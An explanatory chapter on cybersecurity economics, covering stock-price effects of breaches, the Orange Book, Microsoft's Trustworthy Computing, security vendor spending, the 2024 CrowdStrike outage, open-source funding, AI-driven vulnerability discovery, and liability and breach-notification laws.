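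*An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (Telang and Wattal, 2007) studied 147 announcements of software flaws. The vendor's shares fell by about 0.6% on average, and further if the flaw was severe or the vendor had no fix ready. Small vendors and those with more competitors also lost more, as one would expect if customers punish only the vendors they can easily leave.

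The 0.6% loss can't be typical of ordinary flaws. A large software company may announce 50 flaws in a year, and at 0.6% each it would lose a quarter of its value. The announcements in the study came partly from newspapers, which report unusual cases, and investors presumably expect some routine flaws.

Companies that suffer a breach also have modest losses. *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) studied attacks on US public companies between 2005 and 2017. When the attackers took customers' financial information, share prices fell roughly 1% over the three days around the announcement, a loss far larger than the direct costs of the attack. Share prices reacted little to other attacks. Sales growth also slowed at large companies and retailers, which is better evidence than a share price that customers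 themselves responded. *Much Ado about Nothing* (Richardson, Smith and Watson, 2019) examined more than 800 breach disclosures and found an average loss of less than 0.3%. It concluded that, apart from a few catastrophes, breaches cost companies too little to make them invest much more in security.

None of these studies can separate lost customers from investors' other concerns, such as fines, lawsuits and repairs. They also leave out private companies, and breaches that nobody discovered or that no notification law required companies to disclose.

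These studies provide even less evidence about how long the loss lasts. A typical share price moves by perhaps 2% a day for unrelated reasons. Averaging over 150 announcements reduces the uncertainty from these movements to about 0.2 percentage points on a single day, which is small enough to detect a fall of 0.6%. Over the next three months, the uncertainty grows to about 1.3 points, which is too large to detect a lasting loss of 0.6%.

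### The Orange Book

The US government once tried to create the missing demand. By 1970 the Air Force's transport command wanted a computer that could hold some classified information while people without security clearances used it for other work. A Defense Department task force concluded that nobody could build such a system safely with existing technology, and that ordinary commercial software would not have the controls it needed. The government spent much of the next decade funding research on security kernels, which are small operating system cores that check every attempt to read or change data and are simple enough for experts to analyse completely.

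In the late 1970s Stephen Walker, a computer scientist at the Defense Department, changed the plan so that computer companies would build the secure systems as part of their normal business and the government would evaluate them. In 1983 the government published its criteria, known as the Orange Book. The ratings, from lowest to highest, were D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. A C2 system let users decide who else could open their files, and it kept records of what people did. From B1 upwards, the system itself had to stop a program from copying secret data into a file that people without clearance could read. A1 also required a formal proof that the design matched a mathematical model of security.

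The officials expected companies to start at C2 and move to higher ratings as the market grew. They called B1 "training wheels". Lipner reports that they assumed ordinary businesses would want the stricter controls too.

In 1981 Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, conceived a security kernel for its VAX computers that would let one machine run several operating systems at different levels of secrecy. The company aimed for an A1 rating and had a working prototype by 1984, but external customers began full tests only in late 1989. By then the VAX models it ran on were slow and expensive compared with newer ones, and many customers had moved from large shared computers to individual workstations. The kernel also did not support Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in an office, and the government restricted exports of B3 and A1 systems, even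 to close allies. Digital cancelled the project in 1990.

Lipner, the manager responsible, judged that the company would lose less by cancelling the product than by selling it. Some of his colleagues thought there were enough customers. Other systems' sales suggest he was right. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to reach A1, sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. Cryptosmith's *LOCK*, an account of a system meant to exceed A1, describes a couple of dozen installations in military command centres as a modest success. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system and then gave it to Walker's consulting company.

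The government had said for years that it needed high-assurance systems, but individual agencies did the buying. An agency would ask for strong security in its request for bids and then waive the requirement when it saw the alternatives. High-assurance systems were expensive because few people bought them and out of date because evaluation took years, so the next agency had a reason not to buy them either. Banks might have supplied the missing demand, but they worried more about someone altering their records than reading them, and they had no use for military secrecy levels.

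The products were partly to blame for weak demand. A system based on the favoured security model was almost unusable when the Naval Research Laboratory tried it for military email. The evaluation process made matters worse. According to Lipner, evaluators demanded extensive design documents even for C2 products, and vendors hired people to write documents that their own engineers didn't use. Buyers willing to spend more would have kept Digital's kernel going for longer, but they might still have disliked using it.

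The government had more success with a less demanding requirement. In 1987 it adopted the "C2 by '92" policy, which required agencies handling national-security information to use systems rated C2. Before 1992, companies had never completed more than four evaluations a year across all the ratings, but in 1994 they completed 17. Most major vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, so agencies were unlikely to buy an unrated one by accident. The features C2 required are now common, though Lipner doubts whether they were worth the effort and is unsure whether vendors would have added them anyway.

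### Microsoft changes course

On 19 July 2001 a worm called Code Red infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without anyone's help. Code Red used a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's software for running websites. In September another worm, Nimda, spread through IIS, email and shared files. Microsoft had already published fixes for the flaws in its web server, but many customers had not installed them, and keeping up with new fixes was becoming a lot of work.

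The research firm Gartner advised businesses that both worms had hit to look immediately for alternatives to IIS, Microsoft's web server. Switching was realistic because Apache, a free web server, already ran more websites than IIS. In early 2002 John Gilligan, the US Air Force's chief information officer, also warned that the Air Force would give its business to companies that offered better security.

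On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates wrote to all Microsoft employees, telling them to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features, under a programme he called Trustworthy Computing. In February the company stopped normal development of Windows so that about 8,500 people could take security training and look for flaws in existing code. Microsoft planned to spend a month on this, but it took nearly two and cost more than $100 million. That was roughly a third of one percent of the company's revenue that year, which was about $28 billion, not counting the cost of delaying new products.

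Microsoft also changed what it shipped. Windows Server 2003 did not install its web server, IIS, unless the customer chose to, so a flaw in IIS no longer exposed companies that had never meant to run it. A large update to Windows XP in 2004 turned on the firewall by default. From that year the company required most of its products to go through the Security Development Lifecycle, which begins with asking how someone might attack a planned feature and ends with a security review before release. Lipner, who had cancelled Digital's kernel 14 years earlier, created the process.

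*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005), published by Microsoft, reports that the company issued 62 security bulletins rated critical or important in the first year after it released Windows 2000, and 24 in the first year after it released Windows Server 2003. A bulletin can cover several flaws, and the number of bulletins depends on how hard people look for them, so this doesn't prove that the software had 60% fewer flaws. Microsoft also did the counting, and had to rate the older bulletins retrospectively because it had no formal severity scale when Windows 2000 came out. But researchers and criminals were probably paying more attention to Microsoft's software in 2003 than in 2000, which makes the fall more impressive.

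Customers saw less improvement at first because most were still running older software. The Slammer worm spread through Microsoft's database software in January 2003, six months after the company had released a fix, and Blaster attacked Windows that August.

### Why Microsoft's customers got their way

Microsoft's customers could judge the security of IIS after they bought it, because the worms had shut down their servers and they knew which company's software was responsible. By contrast, the Orange Book's customers were supposed to pay in advance for protection against spies. An agency that waived the requirement saved money immediately and would probably never learn whether it had lost secrets as a result.

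The threat to leave was also relatively easy to carry out, at least for web servers. Moving a website to Apache took work, but it didn't require replacing every desktop computer and retraining staff. Microsoft badly wanted to sell more server software, and a reputation for insecurity could have spread to products that were harder to replace. Microsoft also dominated the desktop market by then, so a two-month delay was much less dangerous than it would have been in 1995.

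Security work costs less per customer when a product has more customers. If 100 million people use a product, a $100 million security programme costs a dollar per user. Digital would have had to recover the cost of nine years of development from a few dozen or perhaps a few hundred buyers. Like Trustworthy Computing, C2 worked because vendors could add its features to a product they already sold to everyone.

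The timing of Trustworthy Computing fits well with customer pressure as a cause. In 2001, Anderson had described Windows' weaknesses as a rational business choice, and Microsoft changed that choice within months of two worms that gave its customers a reason to leave. Gates could also have acted partly from conviction, or from fear that governments would start to regulate software.

The Air Force, whose needs had started the work that led to the Orange Book, later found a cheaper way to use its buying power. In 2004 it combined its separate Microsoft contracts into one and asked for a single secure configuration of Windows across the service. The Air Force no longer needed a special operating system, and its individual offices had much less room to waive the requirement.

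## Where do security vendors put their customers' money?

Most organisations buy protection from security vendors as well as relying on the companies that make their software, and they are buying more each year. The research firm Gartner expects them to spend $247.5 billion on information security in 2026, 12.7% more than in 2025 at constant exchange rates (Software Strategies Blog, *Security vendors are outgrowing Gartner’s 12.7% forecast*, 2026). IDC, another research firm, expects a total of $308 billion and growth of 11.8% (Perini and Soltysik, *Global Security Spend to Exceed $300 Billion in 2026*, 2026). The two firms presumably count different things, since their totals differ by about $60 billion but their growth rates differ by less than one percentage point.

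### What organisations buy

*Gartner’s $246.2B Security Forecast shows 10 categories growing 2x to 3x* (Software Strategies Blog, 2026) breaks down an earlier version of Gartner's forecast by product type. The shares below are of that version's $246.2 billion total.

| Type | Spending in 2026 | Share of total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure protection | $42.1 billion | 17% | 14.2% |
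| Managed security services | $32.5 billion | 13% | 11.1% |
| Network security equipment | $27.2 billion | 11% | 14.8% |
| Identity and access management | $23.4 billion | 10% | 11.8% |
| Cloud security | $17.1 billion | 7% | 28.8% |
| Application security | $9.9 billion | 4% | 13.0% |
| Data security and privacy | $7.8 billion | 3% | 13.9% |

Infrastructure protection includes software that monitors individual computers for signs of an attack. With managed services, outside staff do the monitoring for the customer. Identity management controls who can log in to what. Most of the remaining spending goes to consulting and other services.

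Vendors design nearly all of these products on the assumption that the customer's software has flaws. The products are meant to keep attackers out or catch them once they are in. Application security comes closest to dealing with the flaws themselves, but even that category includes filters that shield a faulty program without repairing it. The table leaves out a lot of prevention, because a software company that pays its own programmers to write safer code isn't buying that work from a security vendor.

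Some of this spending is also involuntary. Perini and Soltysik list banks and central governments among the biggest buyers, and attribute much of the growth in Western Europe to regulation.

### Research and marketing

CrowdStrike is one of the largest companies that sell only security. Its main product, Falcon, is a small program that runs on each of a customer's computers and sends data about suspicious activity to CrowdStrike for analysis. CrowdStrike's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with US regulators, shows how the company spent its customers' money. The percentages are shares of revenue.

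| Year ending in January | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.06 billion | $3.95 billion | $4.81 billion |
| Research and development | $0.78 billion (26%) | $1.08 billion (27%) | $1.38 billion (29%) |
| Sales and marketing | $1.14 billion (37%) | $1.52 billion (39%) | $1.83 billion (38%) |
| Cost of running the subscriptions | $0.63 billion (21%) | $0.83 billion (21%) | $1.02 billion (21%) |
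| Marketing per dollar of research | $1.46 | $1.42 | $1.32 |

Its two biggest rivals also spend more on selling than on research. In the year to July 2024, Palo Alto Networks spent about 23% of its revenue on research and 35% on sales and marketing. Fortinet, which sells many of its firewalls as physical boxes, spent about 12% and 34% in 2024.

These figures fit Moore and Anderson's expectation that vendors will put money into marketing when buyers can't judge quality. But many business software companies spend heavily on sales staff, even when their products are easy to judge. CrowdStrike's research spending also grew faster than its marketing spending over the two years, by 77% compared with 61%, while its revenue grew by 57%.

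Much of the marketing money goes to the people who close sales. CrowdStrike paid $705 million in commissions and referral fees in the latest year, some of it for renewals. Its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of all subscriptions in force, rose by $1.01 billion that year.

Neither ratio measures how well customers are protected. Research spending pays for new products to sell as well as better detection, and Falcon now has 33 modules. Vendors report spending on the staff and data centres that run their services under a different heading, so a vendor whose staff monitor customers' networks overnight can look less committed to research than one that sells a device without monitoring. Vendors also buy research by buying companies. CrowdStrike paid about $223 million in 2025 for Pangea, a company that protects AI systems, and CrowdStrike's accountants valued Pangea's existing technology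 at $13 million. Most of the rest was for Pangea's staff and prospects, and none of the price counts as research and development.

Vendors' accounts don't show how many break-ins their products prevent, which is what buyers would really like to know. CrowdStrike advertises a perfect score in the 2025 round of simulated attacks run by MITRE, a US non-profit. Three of its main competitors, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne, didn't take part, so buyers couldn't use that round to compare the four companies.

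A warranty would be better evidence, since a vendor with a bad product would lose money on it. CrowdStrike offers one to customers who pay the company to run Falcon for them. The warranty covers some breach costs, up to a limit, and CrowdStrike has bought insurance against having to pay. The company reports no material costs from its warranties so far. Either its customers suffer few breaches or the terms are so narrow that few breaches qualify.

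### One contract for everything

Customers increasingly want one vendor to handle most of their security. Under CrowdStrike's Falcon Flex, a customer commits to a sum upfront and decides over time which modules to spend it on (CrowdStrike, 2026). In January 2026, Flex customers accounted for $1.69 billion of the company's $5.25 billion in recurring revenue (CrowdStrike, 2026). Six months later, they accounted for $2.29 billion of $5.84 billion.

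A bundle saves the customer from negotiating a dozen contracts. It may also catch more attacks, because a strange login and a strange program on the same laptop are easier to connect when one system monitors both. But bundling makes it harder for a specialist vendor to sell a better tool. If a company has committed $1 million to a platform and spent only $800,000, the platform's own module is in effect free, so the specialist's tool has to be better by enough to justify its full price.

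Software Strategies Blog suggests that the big platforms may be taking over vulnerability management, which means scanning a customer's systems for known flaws and ranking them by urgency. Gartner expects spending on it to grow by 15.7% in 2026, to $4.0 billion. Yet in the latest quarters of the three specialists, revenue grew by only 9.5% at Tenable and 11% at Qualys, and fell by 2.5% at Rapid7.

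The same analysis covers 17 listed vendors, whose combined quarterly revenue grew by $2.53 billion in a year. Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and CrowdStrike accounted for 61% of the increase, though some of Palo Alto's share came from buying another vendor, CyberArk. Size and growth are only weakly correlated across the 17 companies, with a coefficient of 0.31, or 0.18 without Palo Alto.

In November 2026 CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler, which checks the traffic between a company's employees and the internet, for about $43.9 billion in shares (24/7 Wall St., *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal*, 2026). If the deal goes through, more customers will depend on a single supplier for both companies' services, and a mistake by that supplier will do more damage.

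### The outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike had already made such a mistake on 19 July 2024, when it sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers running Falcon, by Microsoft's estimate. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled some 7,000 flights, more than any other US airline. According to Australian Aviation's *Delta Air Lines to face class action over CrowdStrike outage* (2025), Delta put its losses at $550 million, partly offset by $50 million in fuel savings.

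Customers didn't need an expert to judge this failure, because it was public and expensive, and everyone knew the faulty update was CrowdStrike's fault (though CrowdStrike and Microsoft both blame Delta's slow recovery on the airline's old computer systems). If customers ever punish a security vendor, this failure should have led them to do so.

CrowdStrike says that sales took longer to complete after its July 2024 outage, and it gave customers discounts, extra modules and longer subscriptions to make up for the disruption. Its recurring revenue grew by 23% in the year to January 2025, down from 34% the year before. Fast-growing companies tend to slow down anyway as they get bigger, so the outage explains only some of the drop.

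Hardly any customers left CrowdStrike after the outage. The company said at the time that it was keeping about 97% of its subscription revenue at renewal. The customers it had in January 2024 were paying 12% more in total a year later, even after subtracting those who had left, and the increase for the following year was 15%. Most subscriptions last one to three years and can't be cancelled early, which could have delayed departures. But most of the contracts in force at the time of the outage must have come up for renewal by now, and growth has sped up. In the quarter to October 2026, CrowdStrike's revenue was 28% higher than a year before and its recurring revenue was 27% higher, according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026).

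Investors changed their minds just as quickly. The shares lost about a third of their value in the two weeks after the outage, but by the end of January 2025 they were worth 36% more than a year earlier.

The courts have not cost the company much either:

- A federal judge in Texas dismissed the shareholders' suit in January 2026. They did not appeal, so that case is over.
- Airline passengers sued for their delayed and cancelled flights and lost in June 2025. As CrowdStrike (2025) explained, the judge held that a federal law on airline deregulation blocks claims of this kind under state law. The Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld the dismissal on 20 May, and Chiem (2026), in *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*, reports that the passengers then asked all of that court's judges to hear the case.
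- Delta's own suit is the serious one. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* describes its central claim, that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent because it barely tested the update and sent it to everyone at once. A Georgia judge let part of the case go ahead in May 2025, and in early 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence.

Even a win might not bring Delta much. One expert told Security Management that most security vendors' contracts exclude or cap damages like these.

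By January 2026 the outage had cost CrowdStrike $178 million in legal and other expenses, after insurance but not counting the discounts. Delta alone says it lost about three times as much.

Customers were forgiving because, unlike the users of Microsoft's web server in 2001, they had little reason to think that leaving would help. Falcon had not let any attackers in, and every rival also has to send frequent updates to software that runs deep inside its customers' machines. Replacing Falcon would have meant installing new software on every computer in the company. CrowdStrike also promised to release such updates in stages and to let customers delay them, which dealt with the particular failure they had seen. Customers got the repair they wanted without leaving, but they did not make the failure expensive enough to worry other vendors very much.

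Compensating customers with free modules instead of cash also helped CrowdStrike, because a customer that accepts them is using more of its products when the contract comes up for renewal.

### Software that nobody buys

Security vendors need paying customers, but much of the software that everybody depends on is free, and its users have no obvious reason to pay for its security.

OpenSSL is a free program that encrypts the traffic between web browsers and websites. In April 2014 researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. The flaw was two years old, and about one in six of the web's secure servers had it. Banks, shops, governments and even companies that sold security equipment relied on OpenSSL.

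Almost none of OpenSSL's users had been paying for it. Steve Marquess, who handled the project's money, wrote after the Heartbleed bug was announced that the project received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one person working full time. It also earned money from support contracts and consulting, always less than $1 million a year. Much of that work was for customers who needed a version of OpenSSL with a US government security certificate. Customers paid for the certificate and for particular features they wanted, but they were not paying anyone to check the existing code for mistakes.

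After Heartbleed, a dozen technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years to a new fund for important free software. The fund soon paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. Companies of that size could easily have afforded $100,000 a year before 2014.

The same thing happened in 2021 with Log4j, a free component that records what a program is doing. An attacker who could get a program to record a particular line of text could take over the machine. Log4j was part of so much other software that many companies didn't know whether they had it. Its maintainers were volunteers with other jobs, and one of the developers who fixed the flaw had three people sponsoring his work at the time. The dangerous feature was there because a user had asked for it. The maintainers disliked it but kept it so that older programs would keep working.

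A group of large companies pledged $30 million towards a two-year plan for open-source security that would have cost $150 million. The German government's fund for open-source software later paid for work on Log4j. The $30 million is about $1 for every $8,000 that Gartner expects organisations to spend on security in 2026.

Varian's total-effort case predicts roughly this, but there may also be a simpler reason. A security chief can't easily convince the board to donate to an open-source project, since the company's own systems look the same the next day. A scanner that finds every copy of Log4j in the company produces a report about those systems. Vendors can sell that scanner, but they can't sell a better Log4j because the software is free.

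Famous cases like Heartbleed and Log4j may make open source look worse than it is. Many large companies pay their own staff to work on free software such as the Linux operating system. This arrangement works best for projects big enough for a company to build a business on, and worst for small components that sit unnoticed inside other software.

### When AI started finding the flaws

Looking for such mistakes became cheap in 2026. In February Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Code Security, a tool that reads a company's code, points out flaws and suggests repairs. CrowdStrike's shares fell by about 8% that day. Falcon does a different job, so investors were probably reacting to the idea that AI developers might take over security work in general.

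In April Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Instead of releasing the model generally, it offered access to selected companies, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and to groups that maintain important open-source software. The aim was to let them fix their code before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, part of it to the foundation behind Log4j.

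This was a subsidy for some of the work that customers had underfunded. An AI developer also has its own reasons to pay for this work. The programme advertises the model, and a wave of attacks that used Claude would be very bad for Anthropic.

The vendors kept their customers. In its June results, CrowdStrike (2026) quoted its chief executive, George Kurtz, calling the spring "the Mythos moment", when cybersecurity and frontier AI collided. By then the company was presenting AI as a reason to buy more protection. In August, CrowdStrike and Okta, which manages logins, raised their forecasts for the year, and in one evening CrowdStrike's shares rose more than 10% and Okta's more than 19%. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike and Okta shares jump on second-quarter beats and raised outlooks* (2026) reports that executives at both companies credited customers who were deploying AI agents. Executives have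 an interest in giving that explanation, but both companies did make the sales they reported.

The market for protecting AI systems is still small. Gartner (2026) expects it to grow by 68.7% in 2027, to almost $4.8 billion. That implies about $2.8 billion in 2026, or roughly 1% of all security spending. If AI is behind the vendors' good year, it is mostly because worried customers are buying more of the products they already knew.

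Bug bounties, the rewards that companies and projects pay to outsiders who report flaws, have done worse. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, ended their bounty in January 2026 after people flooded them with worthless AI-written reports. That spring the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that rewards people who find flaws in free software, also stopped taking new reports, because AI had made finding flaws much faster but the projects could not fix them any faster. The fund had been giving 80% of each reward to the finder and 20% to the project that had to fix the flaw.

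### Finding and fixing

Finding flaws appears to have drawn more money than fixing them, at least in the spending that can be counted. The bounty fund paid four times as much for finding flaws as for fixing them. Anthropic offered 25 times as much in free use of its model as in donations, although the model can also help write repairs and the free use costs Anthropic less than its list price. The $4.0 billion market for vulnerability management consists mostly of tools that identify flaws.

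But most work to fix software flaws never goes through a market. Microsoft pays its own programmers to repair Windows, and each customer pays its own technicians to install the update. Nobody publishes the total spent on this work, and it could easily be more than $4 billion. The imbalance is much better established for small free software projects, which have no payroll where spending on fixes could go uncounted.

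The results also suggest that repair is the bottleneck. When Anthropic announced its April programme, more than 99% of the flaws that the model had found did not yet have a fix, though that figure was bound to be high so soon after the discoveries. If a project's maintainers can repair 40 flaws a month and an AI model reports 100, the backlog grows by 60 every month. Paying for another maintainer would get more flaws repaired, while paying for a model that finds 200 would help only if it let the maintainers pick out the dangerous ones first.

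AI can do some of the repairs. In a US government contest that ended in August 2025, the competing AI systems found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted in real software, and fixed 43. The organisers gave more points for a working repair than for a discovery. Two months later, Google DeepMind reported that its repair system, CodeMender, had contributed 72 fixes to open-source software in half a year. But a maintainer still has to check that a repair does not break something else, and then everyone who uses the program has to install it.

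The rush causes the most trouble at installation. Once a fix is public, attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out what the flaw was, and AI makes that faster too. Customers who wait two weeks to install the fix are exposed for that time, but those who install every update within the hour are trusting the vendor not to ship another faulty one like that of July 2024. Testing updates first takes staff. If a technician needs a day to test each update, ten updates a month take up half of one person's time, and a hundred would need five people. A company that can't spare five people for testing won't solve that problem by buying another scanner.

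## Do liability, regulation and insurance raise security spending?

In an earlier example, a breach would cost a firm $10 million and outsiders another $30 million. The firm spent $1.24 million on security when $3.47 million would have been best for everyone. Customers rarely pay to close that gap because they can't tell which firms are secure. Lawmakers, courts, card networks and insurers have therefore tried to make poor security cost firms more.

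### Four instruments

In *The Economics of Cybersecurity*, Moore distinguishes four ways the law can be used to improve cybersecurity. A regulator can set safety rules in advance. A court can impose liability after harm occurs. A disclosure law can require a firm to tell people about a breach, and the firm may lose customers as a result. The law can also put a duty on an intermediary, such as an internet provider, that did not cause the harm but is well placed to stop it.

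The table applies rules, liability and disclosure to the firm in the example.

| What changes | Loss the firm counts | What it spends |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 million | $1.24 million |
| A rule demands $3.47 million of security, and a firm that ignores it expects to pay more than $1.12 million in fines | $10 million, plus the fines | $3.47 million |
| Outsiders recover all their losses in court | $40 million | $3.47 million |
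| Outsiders recover a tenth of their losses | $13 million | $1.55 million |
| News of a breach costs the firm $5 million in lost profit | $15 million | $1.74 million |

The rule gets the best result only because this regulator knows the right amount. A court doesn't need to know that amount in advance, but victims have to identify the firm that harmed them. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) cites a survey in which 56% of identity-theft victims did not know how the thief had got their details, so it may be optimistic to assume that victims recover even a tenth of the losses.

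Liability comes in two main forms. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a court thinks reasonable. If the court sets reasonable care at $3.47 million, the firm in the example will spend that much under either form. Outsiders can still expect average losses of $3.35 million, which they bear themselves under negligence.

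According to Moore, legal scholars have found that combining rules with liability works best in theory. Rules work badly when the regulator knows little about the harm or the right standard, and liability works badly when firms often escape it or can't afford the damages. All of these problems are common in cybersecurity.

Intermediaries can help when the wrongdoer is out of reach. An internet provider can often see that a customer's computer is sending spam for criminals, while the customer notices nothing. But the provider gains little by acting, and warning customers leads to expensive support calls, so most providers ignored the problem in 2010. That year, Moore proposed making providers liable for the damage an infected machine does, unless they help clean it up once somebody reports it. Software companies would pay into a clean-up fund based on how many infections came through their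 products, and customers would pay at most about $20. The US Congress had already used intermediaries against online gambling by making payment companies block the transactions.

### Phantom withdrawals

Cash machines offer an early comparison of two liability rules. In the United States, Citibank customer Dorothy Judd denied making several withdrawals charged to her account, but the bank said she must have made them. The judge ruled for Judd because no customer could prove a fault inside a bank's computers. According to Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security*, American banks have since had to refund a disputed withdrawal within 30 days unless they can prove that the customer is attempting fraud.

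In the early 1990s, British banks told customers who disputed withdrawals that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. One police officer came home from holiday, found six withdrawals totalling £460 that he didn't remember making, and complained. His bank had him prosecuted for attempted deception. The trial revealed that the bank had between 150 and 200 other disputed transactions and had investigated none of them. The court convicted him anyway, but he later won his appeal.

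The banks' estimates of how often their cash machines went wrong rose from less than one transaction in a million to one in 34,000. Anderson guessed in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* that the true figure was about one in 10,000. At that rate, someone who used a cash machine every week for 50 years would have roughly a one-in-four chance of being wrongly debited. False claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year, although British bankers said that giving refunds as American banks did would bring an avalanche of them.

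Although American banks bore the cost of the fraud, they spent less than British banks on at least one expensive security item, the hardware security module. This is a tamper-resistant computer that handles customers' PINs so that the bank's own programmers never see them. British banks and building societies used these devices, while most American banks handled PINs in ordinary software. By late 1990, only 300 of at least 1,000 American processing centres had bought one. In cities with a lot of fraud, American banks put cameras on their cash machines, which helped to settle disputes.

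Anderson argues that British banks bought the modules so that they could cite them in court. American banks could gain only the protection the devices gave, and most decided it was not worth the price. Most of the fraud he found came from theft by staff and from careless design and operation. A bank that blames every loss on the customer also makes it easier for its own staff to steal, because nobody looks for the thief.

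Anderson had advised customers in their disputes with the banks, and he gives no comparable fraud rates for the two countries. His evidence is therefore stronger on what the banks bought than on how much fraud the American rule prevented. It still suggests that total security spending is a poor measure of whether liability works, because a bank that can blame its customers may spend more on defending itself against their claims.

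### Chip cards

Until October 2015, American banks usually paid when a criminal used a counterfeit card in a shop. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard then changed their rules so that the shop would pay if the bank had issued a chip card and the shop could not read the chip. A criminal can easily copy the magnetic stripe on an old card, but a chip produces a new code for every purchase.

Suppose a shop sees $2,000 of counterfeit fraud a year and a chip reader costs $500. The reader saved the shop nothing under the old rules, when card issuers bore the loss, but paid for itself in three months once the new rules made shops without one liable. Visa counted about 392,000 shops and other locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015, and more than 3 million three years later. It reported that counterfeit fraud at merchants that had upgraded fell by 87% between September 2015 and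 March 2019. Petrol stations had until April 2021 to upgrade their pumps, and many waited until close to that date, which suggests that liability drove much of the upgrading.

But criminals had other options. The Federal Reserve estimated US card fraud as follows.

| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Online, by phone or by mail | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
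| Total | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion |

Chips don't protect purchases in which the buyer types in a card number. Online shopping was growing anyway, so some of the extra $1.17 billion would have appeared without the new rules. But Europe had switched to chip cards years earlier with a similar result, which Anderson described as diverting fraud without stopping it. According to Murdoch and Anderson's *Security Protocols and Evidence*, the British version of the system was designed to keep fraud under control, not to eliminate it.

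The new rules increased spending on chip readers and reduced the fraud that chip readers can stop. Like the burglar alarms described earlier, they also pushed some criminals toward other targets, here online shops, which already paid for most of the fraud they suffered.

### The payment-card standard

The card networks also introduced a set of security rules, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, in December 2004. These include encrypting card numbers and limiting who can see them. A merchant that breaks the rules becomes liable for fraud under its contract with the networks. Merchants complain that the standard mainly moves costs from the banks to them, and the banks reply that whoever holds the card numbers should protect them.

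Companies pay modest sums per customer after a breach. Moore gives the example of TJX, a retail group that agreed to pay Visa's banks $40.9 million after a breach affecting 46 million cardholders, or about 89 cents each.

Nobody seems to have tested convincingly whether the standard prevents breaches. It applied to merchants everywhere, so researchers have no obvious comparison group. Verizon, which investigates breaches and also checks compliance, reported for years that no company whose card breach it had investigated was fully compliant at the time. This is weak evidence that compliance prevents breaches, because investigators who know a thief got in will usually find a broken rule. Target, another large retailer, passed its assessment in September 2013, and criminals began stealing its customers' card numbers two months later.

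Companies also stopped meeting the full standard between inspections. Verizon found that only 28% of the organisations it checked in 2019 were still following all the rules. These figures show that the standard was hard to keep to, but they can't show how many breaches there would have been without it.

### Breach-notification laws

The evidence on disclosure is much better. In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people when their data is stolen, and by 2018 every other state had passed one too. Because the states acted at different times, researchers can compare those that had a law with those that did not yet.

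Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti found that data breach disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1% (Romanosky and colleagues). They used identity theft reports that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, between 2002 and 2009. Their 800 observations covered the 50 states in half-year periods, and their analysis accounted for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends.

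That reduction could have come from companies protecting data better or from victims acting quickly, for example by blocking new loans in their names. Only the first would mean more security spending. It is hard to tell which happened by counting breaches, because companies start reporting breaches they used to keep quiet when a law requires it, which makes breaches appear to rise.

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) measures how companies responded by how new their web server software was. Websites usually reveal which version they run, and an archive had been saving this information for years. Using these records for 213,810 companies, the paper compares those based in California with those elsewhere. The Californian law made the Californian companies' software 1.8–2.8% newer. In one estimate, this came to about ten days for the average company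 and about a month for those with the most popular websites. Companies elsewhere also had to obey the law if they had Californian customers, so the comparison may miss some of its effect, but the average improvement is still small.

Evidence from a longer period is less encouraging. In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Vaaler and Greenwood (2023) examined 2005 to 2019 and found no fall in the number of breaches or records lost. Like Romanosky and colleagues, they found less identity theft in the years to 2010, but they found no effect over the whole period. The reporting problem may affect their count of breaches, and other researchers who followed individual firms have found fewer breaches after the laws.

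Some of the disagreement may come from treating all the laws as the same. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, examined their provisions separately. He compared states that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states whose identity-theft reports had followed a similar path beforehand.

| Provision | Change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Companies must notify a state regulator | About 10% fewer |
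| The law also covers encrypted data | About 10% fewer |
| Basic duty to notify customers, or a right for victims to sue | About 3–5% fewer |
| Companies must report even breaches they consider low-risk | About 5% more |

A regulator can investigate a company and seek damages, which a customer who receives a notification letter usually can't. The increase in the last row is harder to explain. Perhaps people who receive many harmless warnings stop reading them.

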